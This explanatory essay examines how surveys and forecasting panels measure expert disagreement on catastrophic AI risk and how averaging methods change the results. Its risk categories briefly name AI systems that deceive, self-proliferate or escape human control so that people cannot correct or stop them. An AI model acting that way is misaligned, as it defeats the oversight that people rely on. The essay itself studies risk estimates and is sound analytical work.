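# How much experts disagree about which AI capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and why

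## What experts are asked and how their disagreement is measured

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI systems, or people using them, will do harm on a very large scale. The harm might be an engineered epidemic, an attack that shuts down power grids or, at the extreme, human extinction. No AI system has yet caused a disaster of that size, so researchers can't calculate a rate from past cases. Instead they use elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ratings from people. The nuclear industry does the same for accidents too rare to leave useful statistics.

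Over the past decade, researchers have put such questions to thousands of AI scientists, to forecasters with good records on other subjects, and to specialists in biology and computer security. The answers differ by factors of ten to a thousand, partly because the respondents disagree about what AI can do and what would follow, and partly because they were answering different questions. The second reason is easy to miss when the public sees only a single percentage.

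### From a capability to a harm

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting a biology experiment. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, defines the term to also include how competently the system does it and under what conditions. Both matter because a language model that cannot write working malware on its own may still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some.

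*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a typical list of the capabilities that worry specialists: knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. It also separates capabilities, or what a system could do, from propensities, or what it tends to do. Testers can miss either, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the system might produce.

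A capability on its own harms nobody. Someone has to use it (or the system has to act unprompted), the attempt has to succeed, and the success has to do damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the misuse of AI into four quantities, which multiply:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

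As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each launch ten attacks a year, one attack in 20 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. AI could raise all four numbers. Easier tools could draw in new groups, automation could allow more attempts, better code could get past more defences, and attackers could go after richer targets. If each number rises by half, the expected harm rises about fivefold.

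Disagreement multiplies in the same way. If two specialists differ by a factor of three on each of the four terms, always in the same direction, their overall estimates differ by a factor of 81, even though neither would find any single estimate of the other's outlandish. The chance of success is itself often the product of several probabilities. An attack with five necessary steps succeeds about one time in three if each step works 80% of the time, and about one in 32 if each works half the time.

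Murray and colleagues estimate each quantity first for a world without AI (the baseline) and then for a world in which attackers have it. The uplift is the increase over the baseline. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, has no such baseline because it cannot occur without AI.

Much confusion in this field comes from mixing up capabilities, types of risk and outcomes. Cyber-offence is a capability. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is a type of risk, which requires a capable system, people with a motive and a target they can reach. Extinction is an outcome, and many capabilities could contribute to it. Most surveys ask about types of risk or about outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction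 or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Someone who answers 5% may be thinking of engineered viruses, of AI systems that escape human control, or of no specific cause.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer by asking about 24 types of risk. Several of these, such as competition between developers and the concentration of power, are conditions of society that no test of a model could detect. Another type, "dangerous capabilities", combines deception, weapons development, persuasion, cyber-offence, AI development and self-proliferation in a single rating. It also overlaps with the category of weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

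Only a few studies ask experts directly about capabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) gave their panel 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a stated level of skill. In one, a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The panel estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic if that happened. Such an estimate is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event assuming that another happens.

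In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did something similar for hacking. They showed specialists benchmark tasks of rising difficulty and asked, about each task, how well an attacker would do with a model that could solve that task and easier ones, but little beyond them. Both studies tie a number to a capability. But neither can establish which capability is more dangerous, because each covers only one field and they count different things, epidemics for biology and dollars for hacking.

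### Who answers

Mass surveys of AI researchers have the largest samples. Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The sample was large enough to give randomly chosen subgroups different wordings of a question and measure how much the wording alone changed the answers. The respondents know the technology and have watched it develop, but they have no particular training in forecasting and little reason to know how hard it is to grow a virus or how a hospital network recovers from an attack. They also aren't asked to defend their estimates before submitting them.

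Forecasting panels are smaller and slower. The best-known example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts, only about 30 of whom specialised in AI. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts.

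Questions about 2050 or 2100 will not resolve in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. This encourages care, but it may also favour people who know their peers well, and superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Superforecasters' record is also mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and it is unknown whether their skill carries over to forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

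The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, from May and June 2026.

Specialist panels are made up of people chosen for their knowledge of a field, not for their accuracy as forecasters. Murray and colleagues' hacking study took its human estimates from only nine cybersecurity experts, who worked on a single attack scenario. Williams and colleagues recruited 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, along with 22 top generalist forecasters for comparison. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts, but each rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

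The last of these was a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, they circulated anonymous comments and charts of the answers. Experts who had misread a definition could correct their answers, and because the comments were anonymous, nobody had to defer to a well-known expert.

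Specialists can assess each step in the chain separately, which a generalist usually cannot. But they may have chosen their field because it alarmed them, and many volunteer for these studies for the same reason. Knowing laboratory work well also does not guarantee good forecasts about it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found that superforecasters came closer than virologists to predicting the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI.

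### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Every study sets its own threshold, and the thresholds span an enormous range.

| Harm that counts | Period | Must AI be the cause? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date, or 100 years | Yes | Grace and colleagues |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Yes | Hadshar, on the 2022 tournament |
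| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Yes | Hadshar; Forecasting Research Institute |
| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to rights or democracy | 2025 to 2030 | Yes | Saeri and colleagues |
| More than 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | The year 2028 | No | Williams and colleagues |
| At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages from a human-caused outbreak | The year 2028 | No | Parry and colleagues |
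| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages | By the end of 2050 | Yes | Forecasting Research Institute |

Ten percent of humanity is roughly 800 million people, which is 800 times the death toll Saeri and colleagues use as their threshold for catastrophe. For this reason, they warn against comparing their percentages with the tournament's. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that the tournament's organisers split the broad idea of existential catastrophe into two questions, one about extinction and one about the deaths of 10% of humanity.

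The same experts give very different probabilities when the threshold for harm changes. In the 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages by 2050 at 62%. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Any of these figures could be reported as the experts' estimate of major AI harm.

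These definitions join their criteria with "or", so an event needs to meet only one of them. A software failure that kills nobody can still qualify if it costs $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues concede that the harms they placed on the same level may not be equally severe. For example, a lasting authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

Periods cause trouble as well. A risk of 0.3% a year sounds negligible next to a 10% risk by 2100, yet if it stayed constant it would add up to about 20% over 75 years. (Few people expect any AI risk to stay constant, which is why nobody should convert these figures casually.)

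The epidemic questions cover outbreaks that people cause, by accident or on purpose, whether or not AI played any part. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the Williams study gives a median baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models match the top virologists. Only the increase of 1.2 percentage points comes from that capability, so reading the whole 1.5% as the risk from AI would overstate it.

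Using the same threshold is not enough to make two panels comparable. An audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, while the researchers' was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap to several likely causes, including a self-selected audience, a phrase added to the question, the use of ranges instead of a free numerical answer, and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

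### Measuring the spread

If a panel of nine people answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median would be the middle answer, 2%. The mean, which is the sum divided by nine, would be about 11%, and more than half of it would come from the one person who said 60%. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, here 0.5% to 10%. It describes the middle half of the panel and doesn't show how extreme the other answers are.

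Some studies report only the width of the interquartile range. Grace and colleagues give a median of 5% for their main extinction question and an interquartile range of 19 percentage points. The lower end must be between 0% and 5%, so the upper end is between 19% and 24%. The two ends would differ 20-fold if the lower end were 1%, and about 190-fold if it were 0.1%. Parry and colleagues report both ends. Their forecasters' median for a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. The ends of that range differ 200-fold, but it is less than one percentage point wide, so its width alone would make the forecasters look nearly unanimous compared with the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed.

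When probabilities are small, the ratio between two estimates measures disagreement better than the difference does. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% differ by 0.99 percentage points, as do estimates of 50% and 50.99%, which hardly disagree. But 1% is 100 times 0.01%. If the event would kill 800 million people, the lower estimate implies 80,000 expected deaths and the higher one 8 million, so a precaution that looks wasteful on the lower estimate may look worthwhile on the higher one.

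Ratios have weaknesses too. They hide disagreement near the top of the scale. Estimates of 90% and 99% differ by a factor of only 1.1, although the first leaves a 10% chance of avoiding the catastrophe and the second only 1%. Ratios also don't work when an estimate is zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, found that 7 of 163 forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0. Its calculations leave out such answers, which makes the ratios computable but excludes the least worried forecasters.

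All of these measures concern the size of a risk, but experts can also disagree about how risks rank. Suppose one expert puts the risk from biological attacks at 10%, cyberattacks at 5% and loss of control at 1%, and another gives 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100 for every risk, but they would still agree on which one to tackle first. A third expert who answers 1%, 5% and 10% is about as alarmed overall as the first but has the opposite priorities.

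When experts disagree about how large the risks are, they may also disagree about how much cost or delay to accept for safety. Deciding where to spend the available money depends on how they rank the risks. The tournament's two groups gave very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but both gave AI the largest share when Hadshar's colleagues asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

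Rankings also depend on the criterion each respondent uses. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven AI-related scenarios deserved, and note that a respondent might be concerned because a scenario seemed especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. Two researchers could therefore rank the same scenario first while disagreeing about its probability and the damage it would do.

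## How far apart AI researchers and forecasters are on the overall risk

Most estimates that reach the public come from individuals. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists several well-known people's probabilities that AI will cause human extinction. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, puts it above zero. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives 10–25% and Elon Musk 10–30%. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, says more than 80%, and the author Eliezer Yudkowsky more than 95%.

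Surveys show how many people fall at each point on the scale, which a list like this doesn't. They find much the same range within a single profession.

### What AI researchers answered

The largest survey with published risk estimates is the one Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 authors and offered each $50 to complete a questionnaire that took around 16 minutes. Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. One asked them to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other, which had three randomly assigned versions, asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

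| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The answers are spread widely around the 5% that newspapers mostly reported. On the first question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave at least 10%. About one in ten respondents gave 25% or more.

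The respondents are hard to sort into optimists and pessimists. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT was released and researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that outdo people at every task by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. The typical researcher did not become more pessimistic about the outcome, though. The median risk stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

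AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but the results do not appear to have come out. Grace (2025), who leads the survey, wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that they were coming soon. The creator of a prediction market about them, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting in March 2026. The published estimates therefore predate three years of rapid progress.

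*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys used different questions and samples, which may explain part of the rise. The new result also doesn't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone who puts the risk at 2% could reasonably favour slowing down.

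### How much the wording matters

Respondents were assigned versions of the question at random, which makes the groups comparable, and their answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by humans losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the control question should get a lower probability than the general one. Instead, its median was 10%, against 5% for the general question, and its mean was about three percentage points higher. In samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between the means. Presumably a concrete story about losing control makes the danger easier to picture.

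The five-way question shows a similar inconsistency. The mean probability for "extremely bad" was only 9%, against 14–19% when the researchers asked about extinction directly. The 9% figure ought to be the higher one, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and perhaps other disasters too, and the researchers told respondents to assume that very capable machines will exist. People who must divide 100 points among five boxes may leave fewer for the last one.

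Changing the version of the question moves the median by a factor of two at most, whereas answers to a single version ranged from below 1% to far above 25%. Some of that range may still come from the wording, because two people can read the same sentence and imagine different events. Grace concedes that it isn't clear what the respondents had in mind. "Disempowerment" could mean a world in which machines make all the important decisions while billions of people live on comfortably, and some write-in comments did mention outcomes other than extinction.

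Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, found a much larger wording effect in another study, where they asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

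If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their median answer of 5% is weak evidence of what they believe. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they are. A researcher whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to type a whole number, will type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had presumably met other examples of rare events, yet they gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest.

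That defence works well for the median but less well for the bottom of the range, where Grace allows that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. This matters when measuring disagreement by ratios, because if someone answers 1% but means 0.001%, the gap between them and a colleague who answers 10% is a factor of 10,000 rather than ten.

The same researchers also give inconsistent dates, and this inconsistency is harder to blame on the strangeness of the subject. They give machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but don't give full automation of every occupation the same chance until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The expected wait for the first milestone also doubled, from 17 years to 34, when researchers were asked for the probability by a given year instead of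 the year for a given probability.

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Existential threats were not their main concern. This is compatible with Grace and colleagues' results, because a person can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about something that is already happening. An open question like this one measures what comes to mind first, while Grace and colleagues' closed question asked for a number that many respondents had perhaps never thought about.

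Critics have also attacked the framing of the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the headlines about a 5% chance of being wiped out, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions approach AI from the standpoint of existential risk. In the *FAQ*, Grace answers that half of the respondents were asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the word "extinction" appeared, and that the direct extinction question came at the end. This answers the charge that the questionnaire covers only extinction. But asking everyone twice about the end of humanity still implies that the possibility is worth estimating, and the UCL result suggests that many respondents would not have raised it themselves.

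### The researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the people contacted for Grace and colleagues' *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) never took it. A reader commented that this probably biased the result, because researchers who see little danger may not have opened the survey. This concern is serious because the respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome make up 58% of the sample but only about 9% of everyone contacted.

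Grace replies that most people who declined could not have known the survey asked about risks, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Around 15% of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who started answering, 95% finished. The survey's 15% response rate is also respectable for a mailing of this size. Grace says the UCL survey got 4%.

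Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is the best evidence that the survey's estimates weren't raised by alarmed people being more likely to respond, since someone who has discussed a subject a few times at most is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire out of alarm about it.

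So worried people who were keen to take part do not account for the 5%. It is harder to rule out sceptics' refusal to take part as an explanation. Grace knows of a few such sceptics and cites a very small informal poll in which they might make up a tenth of the non-respondents. In 2024, twelve people explained why they had declined, and two of them included concerns about what such research might lead to among their reasons. One concern was that long-term risks would draw attention away from systemic problems.

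These refusals could matter if enough of them came from sceptics. Suppose that a tenth of the non-respondents stayed away because they think the danger is exaggerated, that all of this group would have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Then about 53% of all the researchers contacted would still give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so the median would still be at least 5%. It would fall lower only if the sceptics made up roughly one in six non-respondents, which isn't a huge margin. The spread is more robust than the median, because even then about a third of researchers would give 10% or more.

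Respondents also differed from non-respondents in other ways, but not all of these would have skewed the results in the same direction. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but their median answer on extinction was the same as that of academics. People in Asia also responded less often, and researchers who had studied there gave higher numbers, so a balanced sample might have shown slightly more worry.

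### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were a more varied group, and they answered a narrower question about near-total extinction by a set date. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Median | Confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
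| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The tournament's best-known result is that the AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. This gap is less precise than it looks, because so few AI specialists took part that their interval is very wide and overlaps the superforecasters'. The gap between the superforecasters and the general experts on existential risk is firmer, though those experts have made careers of studying how humanity might end.

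The groups also overlap a great deal. According to Shendruk, answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%. The eightfold gap between the two medians is small compared with the range of answers within either group. Knowing that a participant is a superforecaster should lower one's guess about their answer, but the guess could still be far off.

The tournament's AI experts put the risk at 3%, close to the 5% given by the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The survey's question was broader, because it counted permanent disempowerment and (in most versions) set no deadline, so its number should be higher. The survey respondents spent a quarter of an hour on the whole questionnaire, while the tournament experts spent months debating their forecasts, but the extra effort seems to have made little difference to the typical expert's estimate.

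Months of debate also barely changed the gap between experts and superforecasters. If the two groups had disagreed only because each lacked the other's information, exchanging it should have brought them closer.

Some of the short-range questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Because the superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy, this large error weakens the case for preferring their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk. It doesn't show that the experts' estimate is right, since a forecaster could misjudge how soon AI will solve olympiad problems and still be right that extinction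 would take far more than intelligent machines.

### The 2026 panel

The most recent figures come from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The panel answered separately for two near-future scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

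| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two people may give different overall estimates because they expect different AI, or because they expect different consequences from the same AI. This design removes much of the first difference by fixing the speed of progress. In the table, the median expert's estimate varies with speed by a factor of about five for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve for 2030.

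Suppose two experts accept both figures for 2100, but one gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance and the other 70%. If everything that isn't rapid counts as slow, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 7.6%. Disagreement about speed alone can't move an estimate outside the range from 2% to 10%, so forecasters who put the risk at 0.01% or 50% must differ from the median expert about something else, perhaps whether such machines would escape control or how well societies would respond.

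In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into protective rules.

Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller harms than about extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages by 2050 at 70%, slightly above the median expert's 62%. Members of the public put it lower, at 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. So superforecasters think serious harm from AI is likely, even though they give extinction a low probability.

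The experts also disagree about how much of the century's catastrophic risk comes from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a higher share argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a pandemic that begins with a state weapons programme might count as an AI catastrophe because the scientists used AI. Others thought the dangers that don't depend on AI were also substantial.

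### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide spread of forecasts can mean that experts contradict one another, or that each of them is unsure. The usual way to separate the two is the law of total variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first term measures each expert's uncertainty, and the second measures the disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with either 10% or 30% of working hours, with equal probability, and another thinks 30% or 50%, also with equal probability. Each expert's two estimates are 10 points from that expert's mean, so each expert's variance is 100. The two means, 20% and 40%, are each 10 points from the overall mean of 30%, which adds another 100. The total variance is 200, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement.

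*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from the LEAP panel, found that differences between experts' central forecasts account for about half of the total variance in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. These figures cover all the panel's questions, on topics such as electricity use, working hours and AI companionship. If the experts came to agree on their central forecasts but stayed as unsure as they are now, the variance would roughly halve. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and closer to the everyday idea of spread, would shrink by less than a third.

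The finding that half of the dispute is shared ignorance doesn't carry over to extinction, because extinction is a yes-or-no question. On such a question, a forecaster who gives a probability *p* has a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*), and when *p* is small this term makes up nearly all of the total variance. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% differ by a factor of 100, yet the formula attributes only about 0.5% of the total variance to disagreement.

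The result is very different when the probabilities are higher. Answers to the general extinction question in the 2023 survey had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so disagreement accounts for about 39% of the variance. This doesn't necessarily mean the researchers are more divided than the two forecasters, because many of the researchers' estimates differ by a smaller ratio than the forecasters' do.

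### Whether the numbers mean anything

Shendruk thinks estimating the probability of extinction from AI is worthless. An airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash can be calculated from a century of accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. An expert's probability is therefore "a hunch with a percent sign", and averaging a thousand hunches produces another hunch. On this view, the wide spread of estimates is what one would expect from made-up numbers.

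The point about missing data is correct, and no survey design can supply the data. Grace replies that people claimed for years that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false even if the researchers are bad at forecasting. Grace also argues that a government deciding whether to rush or restrain a technology already relies on some guess about the future, and it may do better with the guesses of informed people than with its own unstated ones.

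The first reply seems right to me as far as it goes, since it needs the answers only as evidence of what researchers believe.

The second depends on the researchers knowing more than a minister would. Grace and colleagues say the researchers are among the people best placed to guess because they know the technology, but concede that their answers change with the wording of the questions and may not be an accurate guide even when averaged.

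## Why a few extreme answers can decide the average

The same set of forecasts can give very different averages. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* uses the 2022 tournament's forecasts, converted to yearly rates, to calculate a mean risk of extinction from AI of 0.12% a year. The median is 0.013%, about a ninth as much. Both figures exclude the seven forecasts of exactly zero. The highest of the remaining 156 forecasts (3.19% a year) accounts for about 17% of the mean, and the top eight account for at least 39%.

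Answers like these are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme values dominate the mean. If experts roughly agree about one danger but their estimates for another span several orders of magnitude, the choice of average can decide which danger looks worse.

### Four ways to average

If the experts' probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

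The median is the middle answer, or the halfway point between the two middle answers if n is even. The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest answers and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining answers) / (n − 2k)

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. To combine forecasts, one multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

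pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, this amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, the steps from 0.01% to 0.1% and from 0.1% to 1% are about equally long. On the ordinary probability scale, the second step is ten times longer, which is why large answers count for so much in an arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

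Suppose five experts estimate the chance that each of two capabilities will cause a catastrophe. For capability A they answer 0.6%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 1.5%. For capability B they answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 2% and 20%.

| Method | Capability A | Capability B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.02% | 4.48% | B |
| Median | 1% | 0.3% | A |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.97% | 0.43% | A |
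| Trimmed mean, dropping one answer at each end | 1% | 0.8% | A |

The expert who answered 20% supplies about 89% of B's mean. Without that expert, B's mean would be 0.6%, while A's would still be close to 1%, whichever of the five answers on A was theirs. If the other four answers on B stayed the same, any answer above 2.7% from that expert would give B a higher arithmetic mean than A. For B to have the higher geometric mean, the expert would have to answer about 94%.

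The geometric mean, by contrast, is sensitive to very low answers. If the least worried expert lowers B from 0.01% to one in 100 million, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean drops from 0.43% to 0.07%. A single answer of exactly zero would make it zero, whatever the other four answer. Anyone who uses it on real panels therefore has to discard the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the choice of that number can change the result a lot.

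### Arguments for and against each

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean with a simple model. Suppose one expert on the panel has taken all the available evidence into account, nobody can tell which one, and the others' answers add no information. Then the right probability is the arithmetic mean of all the answers.

The essay's other main argument is that the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts consider outcomes A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean for each outcome is a third, so the total is 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The median for each outcome is 25%, for a total of only 75%.

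Supporters of the geometric mean can rescale the results so that they add to 100%, which is how *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* defines the method for several outcomes. For example, forecasts of 60%, 36% and 4% and of 75%, 5% and 20% combine into 75%, 15% and 10%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that the answer to a question then depends on which other questions the experts were asked. In the example with three experts, the pooled probability of A is 32.5% if they consider only A and 33.3% if they consider all three outcomes. This would be a problem for a survey of AI risks, because adding a new scenario to the questionnaire could change the pooled probability of an old one.

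The best argument for log-odds is that they have done well when tested against real outcomes. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that a formula based on log-odds beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula also pushes the pooled forecast further from 50%, on the assumption that individual forecasters tend to be too timid. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* say that on resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median and the mean of log-odds both did better than the mean of probabilities.

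This record may not apply well to catastrophes. Averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme forecast than averaging probabilities, which improves scores when forecasters have been too cautious, and that alone may explain part of the success. The correction could also distort very low probabilities. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.5 would cut B's 0.43% to 0.03%, a 15-fold reduction based on questions about geopolitics. Testing whether 1% or 0.1% is the better forecast for a type of event would mean following perhaps a thousand cases to see whether the event happened in about ten or about one, which nobody can do for catastrophes.

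The median is simple, and no single panellist can move it far. But it depends almost entirely on the middle of the panel. If the two most worried experts both raised their answers on B to 60%, the median for B would still be 0.3%.

Trimming has attracted much less argument. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends "something like a trimmed median" when a few people are known to be completely wrong. The commenter presumably meant a trimmed mean, since dropping equal numbers of answers from both ends doesn't change a median. But trimming isn't neutral when the answers are lopsided. For capability B, it removes an answer of 0.01% at the bottom and one of 20% at the top. The number of answers to drop is also arbitrary, and B's average is 4.48%, 0.8% or 0.3% depending on whether one drops none, one or two at each end.

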